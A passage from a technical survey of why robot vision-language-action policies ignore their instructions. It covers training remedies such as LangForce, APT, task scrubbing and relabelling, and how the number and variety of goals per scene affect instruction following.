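Strengthening the whole instruction does not have the same effect. Fang and colleagues' *counterfactual action guidance* compares the policy's action with and without the instruction and amplifies the difference. This helped somewhat on their own swaps. But when Zhang and colleagues tested it with a can of soup that had been moved, correct reaches fell from 21 to 5 out of 50, and the robot mostly grasped the butter that now stood in the soup's old place. The method had amplified the stored location along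 with everything else the instruction contributed.

Some models have no usable signal to strengthen. In π0.5, the part of the network that processes an object's name attends to that object's current position in the image at 6.4 times the average level. In π0, this attention is about average or lower, and blocking either route never clearly made the model find a moved object. π0.5 also had no reliable signal for barbecue sauce, and the correction did not help there. A robot can therefore return to an object's old location either because it cannot connect the name to the object or because a stored location overrides that connection.

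### Task memorization or learner overfitting?

OpenVLA-OFT's behavior on LIBERO-Object is task memorization. The scene determines its destination, and a new instruction changes nothing.

The recalled-location failure is closer to learner overfitting. In nearly every episode, a new request sends the arm to a different place, so π0 is using the instruction. But it does so in a way that works on the training tasks and fails when the object is somewhere else.

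This case does not exactly match learner overfitting, which usually concerns an unfamiliar task context, such as a support set with new classes. Here the instruction and the object are both familiar, and only their combination with the scene is new. The policy has also memorized a location for each instruction. It resembles the transformers that Singh and colleagues studied, which used their context to select a stored answer instead of learning from the examples in it.

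Chen and colleagues' analysis explains how both failures can come from the same data. If T is the task, s the scene and ℓ the instruction, then in most of the LIBERO sets

H(T | s) ≈ 0 and H(T | ℓ) ≈ 0

Either the scene or the instruction is enough to identify the task. If each task also has nearly the same movements in every demonstration, a policy can store those movements and use either input to select them, without combining the two to find the named object in the current image. The demonstrations do not determine which solution a model learns, and the six models in Zhang and colleagues' comparison learned different ones.

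The tasks in LIBERO-Goal share a scene, so a policy has to use the instruction and cannot succeed by memorizing one task per scene. But each instruction still comes with nearly the same arrangement of objects, so the policy can memorize one movement per instruction. OpenVLA-OFT followed the new instruction in 97% of the instruction swaps on LIBERO-Goal, but it completed none of the tasks when Zhang and colleagues moved the objects.

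## Training robot policies to depend on the instruction

Strengthening one pathway from the instruction to the robot's actions improved π0.5 only for objects whose names already gave it a usable signal. Most other remedies change how the policy is trained. They add a term to the loss, split training into stages, perturb the visual features that reveal the task, or add new instructions to recorded scenes.

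### Rewarding actions that identify the instruction

*LangForce* changes the objective. It compares a policy that receives the image v and the instruction ℓ with one that sees only the image. By Bayes' rule,

log [ π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v) ] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

The right side measures how much the action a helps an observer guess the instruction ℓ, and its average is the conditional mutual information I(a; ℓ | v).

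To model both policies with one network, the method adds 64 *query tokens*. The part that generates actions receives only the activity at these tokens. The vision-language model reads its input in order, and each token can use only what comes before it, so the order determines what the queries see:

- In the vision-only branch, the order is image, queries, instruction. The queries see only the image.
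- In the instructed branch, the order is image, instruction, queries. The queries see both.

Training minimizes

(1 − λ) · E_instructed + λ · E_vision − β · R

where the E terms are the errors in each branch's predicted movements, λ is 0.3, β is 0.1, and

R = log p(ℓ | v, H) − sg[ log p(ℓ | v) ]

H is the queries' activity in the vision-only branch. The symbol sg marks a stopped gradient, so training treats the bracketed value as a constant. Without it, the network could increase R by getting worse at predicting instructions from images. A second stopped gradient keeps E_vision from changing the vision-language model, so only the action generator learns from the vision-only task.

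R is not quite the quantity in the derivation. H is computed from the image alone, so it has no information about the instruction beyond what the image contains, and R would average zero for every policy if the predictions were perfect. The second term is constant during training, so increasing R amounts to predicting the instruction better from the image.

R nevertheless helped on SimplerEnv. The baseline succeeded in 55.2% of attempts, and the full method in 66.5%. Adding only the query tokens gave 57.5%, and adding both branches without R gave 61.3%, so R accounts for 5.2 points of the 11.3-point gain. The benefit depends on tuning, since success fell to 61.6%, about the level without R, at β = 0.3. Training the baseline to also predict instructions from images raised its success rate to only 56.9%, so instruction prediction alone does not explain the gain. R may push the queries to summarize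 the parts of the image that matter for the task, but the ablations do not test this.

The SimplerEnv gain could also reflect better control. The test has four tasks and no swapped instructions, and the largest improvement, from 54.2% to 79.2%, was in putting an eggplant in a basket. A real-robot test is more informative because its demonstrations covered four vegetables in the same scene. *LangForce* succeeded in 97 of 120 attempts in that test, compared with 71 for its baseline. However, the policy already needed the instruction to fit that training data, so the result does not show that the objective works when every scene has one task. The second branch adds some computation during training but none afterwards, because the robot runs only the instructed branch.

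### Separating what the scene suggests from what the instruction specifies

*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, from December 2025, builds Bayes' rule into the policy itself:

π(a | v, ℓ) ∝ πᵖ(a | v) · L(ℓ | v, a)

The *prior* πᵖ proposes actions that make sense in the scene, and the *likelihood* L scores how well each one fits the instruction. If a cup and a drawer are in view, the prior gives them equal probability, and the likelihood for "pick up the cup" is 0.9 for the cup and 0.1 for the drawer, then the robot reaches for the cup 90% of the time. If the prior has instead learned to give the drawer a probability of 99% in this scene, the same likelihood leaves the cup with only 8%. The prior therefore has to propose other actions besides the scene's usual one.

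Before contact, the method gets this variety from AnyGrasp, a pretrained model that proposes ways to grasp the objects in view. A small network then picks a grasp that fits the instruction. For movements after contact, a generator first learns from the images and actions in half of the demonstrations. The researchers then freeze it, add layers that receive the instruction, and train these layers and the output layer on the other half. Training on demonstrations the generator hasn't seen is meant to stop the added layers from merely reproducing what it has memorized.

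The paper argues that the second stage has to use language, because the frozen generator has already learned what it can from the image and only the instruction can reduce the loss further. But that reduction is at most H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction given the image. The researchers estimated this uncertainty for two of their training sets by having a classifier guess the instruction from a random frame. It was 0.072 for simulated pick-and-place data with 75 instructions, and only 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ for LIBERO-Object, where the instruction could therefore reduce the second stage's loss by almost nothing.

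LIBERO-PRO is a version of LIBERO that changes the instruction or the scene after training. When the instruction named a different object in a LIBERO-Object scene, the method succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 1% for π0.5. The paper attributes the method's low score to the limited variety of instructions.

On the pick-and-place data, the Bayesian method succeeded with familiar objects 84% of the time, compared with 48% for π0.5. Much of this gap came from control errors, because π0.5 usually interpreted the instruction correctly but then missed the grasp. The π0.5 baseline also seems to have been weak. When Xu and colleagues later ran π0.5 on the same benchmark, it matched the 84% and beat the Bayesian method's published results with new objects, containers and surroundings.

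An ablation gives better evidence for the factorization. The researchers removed the separate grasping phase and compared two-stage training with ordinary training. The ordinary version did much worse and often failed to follow instructions, even for familiar objects. The two-stage method requires 400,000 training steps for the prior and 200,000 for the likelihood, and it depends on the quality of the grasping model.

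### Training the action generator first

*Action-expert pretraining*, or APT, keeps the two stages but drops the separate grasping model and the frozen prior. Xu and colleagues argue that an action expert (the action generator) that starts from random weights learns visual shortcuts first, and that its gradients then damage the vision-language model's language ability.

In the first stage, the action generator therefore learns from images and actions while the vision-language model stays frozen. In the second, the researchers double the generator's layers from 10 to 20, add the instruction, and train all the layers. A gate controls how much each layer takes from the vision-language model:

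next input = previous output + σ(wᵢ) · φᵢ(v, ℓ)

Here φᵢ is the activity at one layer of the vision-language model, and σ converts the learned number wᵢ into a value between 0 and 1. The gates are meant to add language without disrupting the movements learned in the first stage.

This order clearly helps in the ablation, though it is not obvious that it should, since a policy trained on images alone is what a visual shortcut produces. The table shows success on the pick-and-place benchmark for the same architecture with and without the first stage. Both versions also fine-tune the vision-language model.

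| Test | Without first stage | With first stage |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 88% | 98% |
| New objects | 56% | 84% |
| New containers | 66% | 92% |
| New objects and surroundings | 34% | 58% |

Keeping the action generator's gradients from reaching the vision-language model, a common alternative, gave no clear gain without the first stage. The larger gains with new objects suggest that the policy understood unfamiliar names better, although new objects can also require new grasps. The pretraining used four datasets with about two million recordings in total, and each stage took 100,000 steps. When the researchers applied the two stages only to the benchmark's own data, the policy did much worse with new objects.

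*LangForce* was also tested on LIBERO-PRO. In one test, objects swap positions and the instruction stays the same. In the other, the instruction names a different object in the same scene. The table gives averages over the four LIBERO sets.

| Method | Objects moved | Instruction changed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| *LangForce* | 7% | 21% |
| APT, no gradients into the vision-language model | 20% | 18% |
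| APT, vision-language model fine-tuned | 27% | 28% |

*LangForce* handles changed instructions about as well as the first version of APT but does badly when objects move. Xu and colleagues suspect that it ties actions so closely to words that the policy neglects the image. LangForce's objective allows this, because a policy that recalls a fixed location for each instruction, as π0 did in Zhang and colleagues' tests, has high mutual information between instruction and action even if it doesn't use the image to find the named object. However, comparing LangForce with APT does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the two systems also differ in architecture and pretraining.

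### Making the visual clue less dependable

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, leave the demonstrations unchanged and disturb the network's visual features. Their method, *task scrubbing*, adds a small classifier that tries to identify the task from the average of those features:

loss = L_action + w · L_task

The classifier learns to reduce its error L_task. A *gradient-reversal layer* flips the sign of the gradient that reaches the visual part of the policy, so the visual part learns to increase this error.

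This does not remove the clue, since a new classifier could still identify the task from the features after training. Gerigk and colleagues explain that the features keep changing during training while the instruction stays the same, which makes the instruction the easier input to learn from.

The policies were trained on two LIBERO-Spatial tasks, each filmed from a different camera angle, and then tested with the angles swapped. Each arrow in the table goes from the result with ordinary training to the result with scrubbing. "Followed the angle" is the share of swapped episodes in which the robot attempted the task that was paired with that camera angle in training.

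| Model | Followed the angle | Success, swapped | Success, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 99% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 70% → 69% |
| π0.5 | 100% → 28% | 0% → 28% | 66% → 45% |
| MiniVLA | 100% → 0% | 0% → 26% | 50% → 44% |
| SmolVLA | 0% → 0% | 10% → 73% | 62% → 74% |

π0 stopped following the camera angle while its success in the original setting hardly changed, which is good evidence that it uses the instruction more. SmolVLA had not been following the angle, so its gain must come from something else, such as coping better with an unfamiliar view. π0.5 improved in only two of three training runs, and in the third it still followed the angle about 90% of the time.

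The researchers also tried directly penalizing attention to the image. This raised the instruction's measured share of influence on internal activity above 90% in every model they tested. But π0 still followed the camera angle in 68% of swapped episodes, and π0.5 in 79%. A large measured influence therefore does not guarantee that the instruction determines what the robot does.

Scrubbing adds little computation, but it needs task labels and careful tuning. The best w for the camera-angle test ranged from 0.5 to 12 across models. Gerigk and colleagues chose w partly by success on the swapped combinations, so the reported gains may be optimistic. A developer would also need some swapped tests to tune it. Every experiment had only two tasks, and the clues, such as the camera angle or the background, were irrelevant to the movement. But in LIBERO-Object, the groceries reveal the task, and the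 robot has to see them to pick them up, so disturbing those features could harm its control.

### Giving recorded scenes alternative instructions

Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, change the data, so that the same image occurs with several instructions and a different action for each. For recordings of a wheeled robot, the method works as follows:

1. At a point where the robot could have done something else, a vision-language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) proposes another instruction that fits the scene, such as "turn right at the orange table". It also gives a simple command, such as "turn right".
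2. A small policy trained on simple commands generates the movement.
3. The researchers add the new instruction and movement to the training data, paired with the original image.

The idea resembles Li and colleagues' relabelled rewards, which also gave the same recorded states more than one task. Glossop and colleagues justify it with a lower bound on the mutual information, where c is the simple command:

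I(a; ℓ | v) ≥ H(c | v) − H(c | ℓ, v)

Suppose an image occurs equally often with instructions to turn left, turn right and go straight. The entropy of the command given the image alone is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Given the instruction as well, the entropy is zero, because each instruction determines the command. A policy that ignores the instruction is right only a third of the time on this image, so its training error is high.

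In 27 navigation tasks across three real environments, the model trained with the alternatives had a 27% higher success rate than the same model trained without them. The researchers also say success roughly doubled, so the 27% is presumably in percentage points. They also ran ten trials on each of six robot arm tasks. Training with the alternatives doubled success when other objects were in view, but made little difference when the image alone revealed the task. Better control of the arm should have helped in both cases, so this is the most direct evidence among these methods that a gain came from using the instruction.

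The added data are imperfect. Human judges rated about 70% of the alternative navigation labels as correct, and some of the generated movements would probably have caused a collision. The robot never carried out the alternatives, so the data include no images of what would have happened next. The method also takes a lot of labelling. The researchers generated 86,000 alternative movements for navigation and 500,000 instructions and actions for the arm.

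Kondoh, Ota and colleagues (2026), in *CounterAlign*, use relabelling to show the network what is wrong. They pair a recorded movement with an instruction for another task, choosing one that is neither almost identical nor obviously unrelated. One classifier, D_rel, learns to tell matched pairs from mismatched ones. Another, D_adv, learns to tell recorded movements from the policy's own. Together they supply a reward:

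r = (1 − w) · log D_adv + w · log D_rel

Some movements suit more than one instruction, so labelling every altered pair as wrong would give the classifier some incorrect labels. The researchers therefore leave a pair unlabelled when they replace both the instruction and the movement. An offline reinforcement-learning method then estimates the value of each demonstrated movement and gives the higher-value ones more weight in training.

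This requires no new recordings or annotations, but unlike in Glossop and colleagues' method, the policy still imitates only the original demonstrations, so its training data never includes the right movement for an alternative instruction. Even so, average success on LIBERO-PRO rose from 25% to 41% when the instruction changed and from 27% to 41% when objects moved. When the objects' appearance changed, however, success on LIBERO-Object fell from 89% to 80%.

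### What an objective cannot supply

Suppose a cup and a drawer are always in view, but every demonstration opens the drawer. The mutual information between instruction and action is then zero on the training data, whatever the policy does. An objective can still penalize the policy for opening the drawer when the instruction is "pick up the cup", as Kondoh and colleagues' reward does. But it cannot provide the cup's location or a way to hold it, which have to come from other scenes, pretraining, or another model such as AnyGrasp or Gemini.

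A small experiment by Fang and colleagues shows how much difference a few demonstrations of alternative tasks make. They fine-tuned π0.5 on a real robot with 20 demonstrations of each scene's usual task and up to two of each alternative. They tested it with and without counterfactual action guidance, their method for amplifying the instruction's effect while the policy runs. The table gives total successes across four alternative tasks.

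| Demonstrations per alternative | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Without demonstrations of the alternatives, guidance helped on only one task and left the other three at zero. Two demonstrations without guidance helped far more, and combining demonstrations with guidance worked best. Fang and colleagues note that guidance cannot create a skill that the policy lacks.

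They also measure choosing the right object separately from completing the task. In their simulated instruction swaps, the best version of guidance raised the share of attempts in which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8% to 46.3%. The share in which it completed the task rose only from 13.2% to 21.7%, so the policy often chose the right object and then failed at the movement. This version runs a second, vision-only policy alongside the first, which nearly doubles memory use and raises the time per prediction from 80 to 133 milliseconds.

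One way to avoid training the second policy is to leave out the instruction at random during training, so that one network learns to act both with and without it. This is common in image generation, but here it made results worse. On one set of swaps, π0.5 touched the requested object in 9.5% of attempts, down from 39.3% with ordinary training and no guidance. If the image already reveals the task, training without instructions teaches the policy to rely on the image.

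*LangForce* itself recommends collecting more scenes that allow several tasks, which it calls the fundamental solution. It argues for a new objective because large one-task datasets already exist and would be expensive to replace. That is reasonable if those datasets contain some ambiguous scenes, or if the pretrained model already connects words to objects, because in both cases the information exists but training has not used it.

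### Missing comparisons

The published scores can't be used to rank these methods because the papers report different scores for π0.5. In the LIBERO-PRO test that changes the instruction in LIBERO-Spatial scenes, π0.5 scored 1% in Xu and colleagues' results and 55% in Kondoh and colleagues'. Averaged over moved objects and changed instructions, APT beat its π0.5 baseline by about 16 points and Kondoh and colleagues' method beat its own baseline by about 15, but the two baselines differed by 15 points.

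The test of *LangForce* against APT is the only direct comparison between two of the training methods in this section. A fair ranking would require training the same pretrained model on the same demonstrations with each method, and recording which object the robot reaches for as well as whether it succeeds. Task scrubbing still needs a test with many tasks that can be identified from the objects in the scene. Another useful experiment would compare a new objective, relabelling, and a few real demonstrations of alternative tasks in each scene, with the same budget for each. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that the demonstrations would be hard to beat, but those results cover only four tasks with ten trials each.

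## How the number and variety of goals matter

Two demonstrations of each alternative task helped Fang and colleagues' robot more than guidance alone did. These demonstrations added goals to scenes that the robot already knew. Robotics researchers often call any such addition "diversity", but the word covers four quantities that affect training differently:

- The *number of goals* is how many distinct goals occur in training.
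- *Goals per scene* is how many of them occur in the same scene.
- *Scenes per goal* is how many scenes the same goal occurs in.
- The *distance* of a new goal is how much it differs from the goals in training.

### A grid of scenes and goals

The table shows four hypothetical datasets for training a robot. Each contains at most four scenes, and every pairing of scene and goal that appears in a dataset is equally common. The last three columns give uncertainty in bits.

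| Dataset | Scene A | Scene B | Scene C | Scene D | Goal | Goal, given the scene | Scene, given the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals | cup | drawer | – | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Four goals | cup | drawer | lamp | kettle | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two scenes per goal | cup | cup | drawer | drawer | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two goals per scene | cup, drawer | cup, drawer | – | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Going from two goals to four doubles H(g), but H(g | s) stays at zero because each goal still has its own scene. With a thousand goals in a thousand scenes, H(g) would be about 10 bits and H(g | s) would still be zero, so a policy could ignore its goal at no cost in training loss. A second goal in a familiar scene changes this. If half of the episodes in scene A of the four-goal dataset asked for the drawer instead of the cup, then

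H(g | s) = ¼ × 1 + ¾ × 0 = 0.25 bits

Extra goals in scenes of their own can still help indirectly by delaying memorization, as extra tasks did in the transformer experiments.

The last column matters because a policy can recall a location for each instruction whenever the goal determines the scene. This is possible in LIBERO-Goal even though H(g | s) is 3.3 bits. Giving each goal two scenes that require different movements prevents this, but a policy can still rely on the scene alone. Only the dataset in the bottom row penalizes both shortcuts.

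The quantities are also linked. On average,

goals × scenes per goal = scenes × goals per scene

because both sides count the pairings in the data. An experimenter who changes one of these numbers therefore has to change another.

### More goals

Veeriah, Oh and Singh (2018), in *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on thousands of goals in a small grid world with two rooms, a door between them, a switch in each room that opens or closes the door, and a block that the agent can push. The agent sees an image of the whole grid, and its goal is to make the grid match another such image exactly. Any of the 5,728 possible images can be the goal.

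The network estimates Q(s, a, g), the value of action a in state s for goal g. At each time step, it draws 32 recorded steps and 16 goals from memory. It updates its estimates for those goals regardless of which goal the agent was pursuing when it took the steps. When all goals were available in training, the agent learned to reach every one within about 3 million steps. When the researchers withheld a random subset, the agent reached 60% of the withheld goals.

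A comparison agent with the same network and number of updates learned only about the goal it was currently pursuing, and it failed on the withheld goals. But it also struggled with the goals it trained on, so its failure is weak evidence about generalization. The 60% can't be attributed to the number of goals either, because Veeriah and colleagues did not vary it. Their method also pairs recorded steps with randomly chosen goals, so the agent had many goals per state as well as many goals overall. Knowing the state therefore barely helps predict the goal, and H(g | s) can approach log₂ 5,728, or about 12.5 bits.

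*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) varies the number of goals in Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned about one goal from each step, and its average performance fell as the number of goals grew. The paper's method, LEO, updates its estimates for all goals from every step, and its performance levelled off above about 150 goals. Some goals, such as making a stone pickaxe, were easier to learn as part of a larger set, perhaps because easier goals led agents to explore. The experiment measures how many goals an agent can learn at once, but not how well it follows a goal it was not trained on.

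### More features in training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) varied the features of goals. They trained agents to find a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in 8-by-8 mazes. Twelve agents trained on a single object, and another 96 trained on one object and then on a second. The training mazes contained no other object, and the agents received no input specifying the goal.

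Each test maze contained two objects. The researchers used all 276 pairs of 24 objects, some with a colour or shape absent from training, and ran 100 episodes per pair. They recorded which object the agent reached first, if it reached either, and summarized the choices with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess:

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

where V_A and V_B are the two objects' scores. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the clear-cut remaining pairs, so the agents' choices were fairly consistent.

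Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature by averaging the scores of all objects with that feature. Agents ignored most objects, but less so if their training goals had included more distinct colours and shapes, which ranged from two to four in total. Agents with three or four of these features had always trained in two stages, and so for twice as many steps as agents trained on one object. Brown and Young associate the effect with both longer training and more varied features.

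An agent that pursues more objects is not necessarily better at pursuing the right one. These agents received no request for a particular object, so an agent that approached everything would have looked like one with broad goals. Reversing the order of training on two goals that shared a feature, such as colour, could also produce quite different preferences, even though the number of goals and features stayed the same.

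### More objects for a robot to pick up

*Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting closer to that of instructed robots, using reinforcement learning to improve π0.5 at picking up named objects in simulated homes. The main experiment trained the policy on k objects in k scenes each, for a total of 1 to 144 tasks. After training on a single task, the policy was worse than before at picking up new objects. With more tasks, the best method raised success by up to 39 percentage points on new objects and 58 points on familiar objects in new scenes.

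That method trains the policy to produce actions that a critic rates highly. Training the policy to imitate its own successful attempts, without a critic, generalized much less, so having many tasks was not enough by itself. The amount of data also grew with the number of tasks, because the robot made 200 attempts at each.

Korniak and colleagues then varied the number of objects, with one scene each, and found that training on more objects improved success on both new objects and new scenes. They attribute this improvement to the variety of grasps that different objects require. If every object had its own scene, H(g | s) remained zero, so adding objects did not increase the policy's need for its instruction. The researchers did not swap instructions within a scene, so these gains show better control over more objects but not greater use of language.

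*Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) likewise finds that the variety of tasks matters more for transfer than the number of demonstrations per task. However, differences in speed between the people demonstrating a task can make learning harder.

### Several goals in the same scene

Shuffling the MiniImageNet labels within fixed groups gave the same images several possible answers. The closest robotic equivalent is in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025). The paper studied Open X-Embodiment, a large robot dataset assembled from many smaller ones that have little visual overlap. Three policies trained on it were told to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the smaller datasets. All three instead picked up a Coke can, a task from another.

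Xing and colleagues analyse a dataset with two equal halves that share neither goals nor viewpoints. If u is the goal, v is the viewpoint, and the two are independent within each half, the normalized mutual information is

2·I(u; v) / (H(u) + H(v)) = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the entropies of goal and viewpoint within the two halves. With one goal and one viewpoint in each half, C is zero and the measure is 1. With four of each, C is 8 bits and the measure falls to one third. I(u; v) itself is still 1 bit, because the viewpoint still reveals which half an episode belongs to. But it now leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the goal, where before it left none.

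One experiment varied the number of tasks per viewpoint, using ten tasks from LIBERO-Spatial. At first, the tasks shared two viewpoints, with five tasks for each. When the researchers gave every task its own viewpoint, a small vision-language-action model's success on new combinations of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. The number of tasks stayed the same and each still had one viewpoint, so the experiment isolates the effect of tasks per viewpoint as far as possible, given that reducing that number required adding viewpoints. The extra viewpoints made the data more varied but also made the viewpoint a perfect clue to the task. In LIBERO-Spatial, the objects' positions also reveal the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policy used its instruction.

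None of the robot experiments that vary the instruction isolates the effect of the number of goals per scene in this way. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Linear Decodability*) built RoboTwin-IF, a simulated benchmark in which several goals are possible from the same starting image. They fine-tuned OpenWAM, a world-action model, on demonstrations of different goals in the same scenes, and its success rate in scenes outside the training set rose from 11% to 48%. But they report no control trained on as many extra demonstrations with only one goal per scene, so some of the gain may come from practice with the benchmark's objects and robot.

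In a second experiment, Ji and colleagues took scenes with two possible instructions and demonstrated only one of them in each scene. OpenWAM then succeeded in 99% of attempts with the demonstrated instructions and 7.6% with the others.

Adding a small classifier during fine-tuning raised the 7.6% to 54.4% without demonstrations of the other goals. The classifier had to mark which part of the image contained the object or destination in the instruction. Its labels covered both instructions for the same image, so it could not succeed from the image alone. In a test with real robots that had only ever pressed a red button, three models trained this way pressed the green or blue one in all their trials. The method works here because pressing a green button needs almost the same movement as pressing a red one. The method helps the model locate a new target but does not teach it a new skill, and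 one of the three models got worse at grasping in simulated placement tasks.

### When more goals per scene are not enough

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) added 59 tasks to existing LIBERO scenes without changing the objects' starting positions. They fine-tuned π0.5 on different selections of tasks and tested it on added tasks it had trained on.

| Training tasks | Tested on | Before training | After training |
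|---|---|---|---|
| 1 added | 1 task | 3.75% | 90% |
| 5 added, 1 original | 5 tasks | 0% | 28% |
| 5 added, 40 original | the same 5 tasks | 0% | 4% |
| 16 added | 16 tasks | 26.2% | 6.2% |
| 16 added, 40 original | the same 16 tasks | 26.2% | 27.5% |

The 90% success rate does not require language, because the policy had only one task to learn. The 28% average across five tasks, though low, is some evidence of instruction following. The five success rates add up to 140%. If the tasks shared a scene and only one could be completed at a time, a policy that ignored its instruction could total at most 100%. The evidence is weak because each task was attempted only ten times.

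Hou and Zhao attribute the fall from 28% to 4% to dilution by the original tasks, most of which have a scene to themselves and so make ambiguous scenes rarer in the data. However, they used 200,000 training steps in both cases, so the policy also got far less practice on each of the five tasks. Task memorization cannot explain the 6.2%, because a network that had memorized these tasks would do well on them, and the policy had failed to learn them.

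*Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case. The researchers trained a policy called VLA-Adapter on six tasks with the same four objects in the same places, so H(g | s) was log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, if the tasks were equally common. The policy made the same movement for every instruction and never succeeded. Even a policy that always did one of the six tasks would have succeeded a sixth of the time. The researchers' own method succeeded 50% of the time, and 40% with reworded instructions. High uncertainty about the goal limits how well a policy can do without using the instruction, but it does not ensure that training finds a policy that uses it.

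Ambiguity in some scenes also does not teach a policy to use its instructions in others. Xie and Alanwar's policy, trained on all four LIBERO sets, followed swapped instructions in the scene that several tasks shared but not in scenes with one task each. Averaging H(g | s) over a whole dataset hides this difference. *HapTile* (2026), a robot dataset that includes touch, avoids the problem by giving every task two possible end states from the same starting conditions. The instruction specifies which one to produce, so in every task it adds about 1 bit of information that the starting scene does not provide.

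### How rare the conflicting cases can be

Hou and Zhao's dilution result raises the question of how common ambiguous cases need to be. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured this for a related problem. Their agents are not given a goal as input. They may learn the intended goal or a *proxy*, another goal that calls for the same behaviour in most training levels. The experiment therefore tests which goal an agent learns, not whether it uses a stated goal.

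Suppose the two goals call for different behavior in a share α of the training levels, and the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly then loses at most α in average reward. If α is no larger than ε, training that stops within ε of the best possible average reward may produce this agent. The same reasoning applies to the robot that ignored its goal and still succeeded in 97.5% of training episodes.

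The researchers built three kinds of maze:

- In "cheese in the corner", a mouse has to reach the cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. The proxy is to go to the corner.
- In "cheese on a dish", the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish.
- In "keys and chests", the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful. The others have 10 keys and 3 chests, and a mouse that overvalues keys wastes time on them.

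The experiments varied α from 0.001% to 10% and tested the agents on levels where the goals require different behavior. With standard training, which samples levels at random, agents needed an α of about 10% to learn the intended goal in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze.

They then tried training methods based on *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. These methods keep a store of levels with high estimated regret and train on them more often. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so such levels become more common in its training. With an α of 1%, the mouse learned the intended goal in the corner maze under every version of these methods. The strongest version also made small random edits to the stored levels and computed regret exactly by solving each maze. Agents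 trained with it learned the intended goal at every non-zero α tested in all three environments.

Outside such simple mazes, an exact solution is rarely available, and the usual estimate relies on the best reward seen so far. In the key maze, the same editing method did worse than random sampling when it used this estimate. If no available level distinguishes between the goals, there are no useful levels to select, although Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that editing could solve this too if it could create levels that do.

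The thresholds of 1% and 10% do not apply to instructed robots, which have a goal input and usually learn from recorded demonstrations. However, the required share can differ tenfold between similar mazes and depends heavily on how training samples them. A developer with a few ambiguous scenes could similarly sample them more often, though the maze results do not show how well this would work for robots.

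### The same goal in more scenes

To address policies that recall one location per instruction, Chen and colleagues propose adding mirrored versions of each LIBERO scene to training under the same instruction. Mirroring moves an object on the left to the right, so the correct movement changes and the instruction alone no longer determines it. Each training update includes both the original and its mirrored version. If the original and three mirrored versions are equally common, the instruction leaves 2 bits of uncertainty about the scene. But if each arrangement still appears with only one task, H(g | s) remains zero, so mirroring alone does not prevent a policy from ignoring its instruction.

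In a separate experiment, Korniak and colleagues trained on one object in up to 16 scenes. The policy improved on that object in new scenes but did barely better than the original policy on new objects. With a single object, the policy always has the same kind of goal, so it gets no practice telling one request from another.

*EgoVerse* (2026), a collection of first-person videos that people recorded for training robots, includes similar tests on folding clothes and putting a cup on a saucer. Training on more scenes consistently lowered the error in predicted movements in scenes from other laboratories. The researchers also varied the number of demonstrators and found that adding scenes improved results most reliably. These tests measure generalization within a task, since the model does not need the goal to choose between different tasks in the same scene.

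Xing and colleagues trained π0 on a real robot with two target objects, each filmed from its own viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, the robot succeeded 20% of the time and often carried out the task paired with the new viewpoint in training. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints raised success to 75% and eliminated this error. These demonstrations gave each viewpoint a second goal and showed one goal from two viewpoints, so goals per scene and scenes per goal rose together.

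They also generated images of the original demonstrations from the other viewpoint, without adding a goal or recording new movements. Success rose to 55%, which shows that the pairing of goals and viewpoints matters even when the number of goals is fixed. This result cannot show whether the policy benefited from seeing two goals per viewpoint or two viewpoints per goal, because adding the missing pairings changes both.

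### Goals farther from training

Veeriah and colleagues withheld goals at random, so many of the withheld images probably differed from a training goal only in that the agent stood one square away. Their 60% is therefore a result for nearby goals. *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a harder test, in which simulated robots were trained on target positions in one quarter of the workspace and tested on the whole of it. Performance was lower than with training on the full workspace, even for a method with rotational symmetry built in, though that method did better than the same approach without it. About a quarter of the test targets were in the training region, so the average probably understates the drop for targets outside it.

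The distance between two positions is easy to measure, but how similar two objects are depends on what the robot has to do with them. Korniak and colleagues trained policies on either a box or a spatula and tested them on a knife. With the methods that used a critic, policies trained on the spatula did better, presumably because a knife requires a similar grasp. Each policy trained on a single object, so the number of goals cannot explain the difference.

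The same pattern appeared when training expanded from 64 to 144 tasks, which added bottle-like objects such as soap dispensers. With a method that leaves the policy unchanged and uses a critic to choose among its proposed actions, success on wine bottles rose from 24% to 44%. The method that also updated the policy was better on average but reached only 12% on wine bottles, less than the original policy. Training on many goals can therefore still make a policy worse at a goal unlike most of them.

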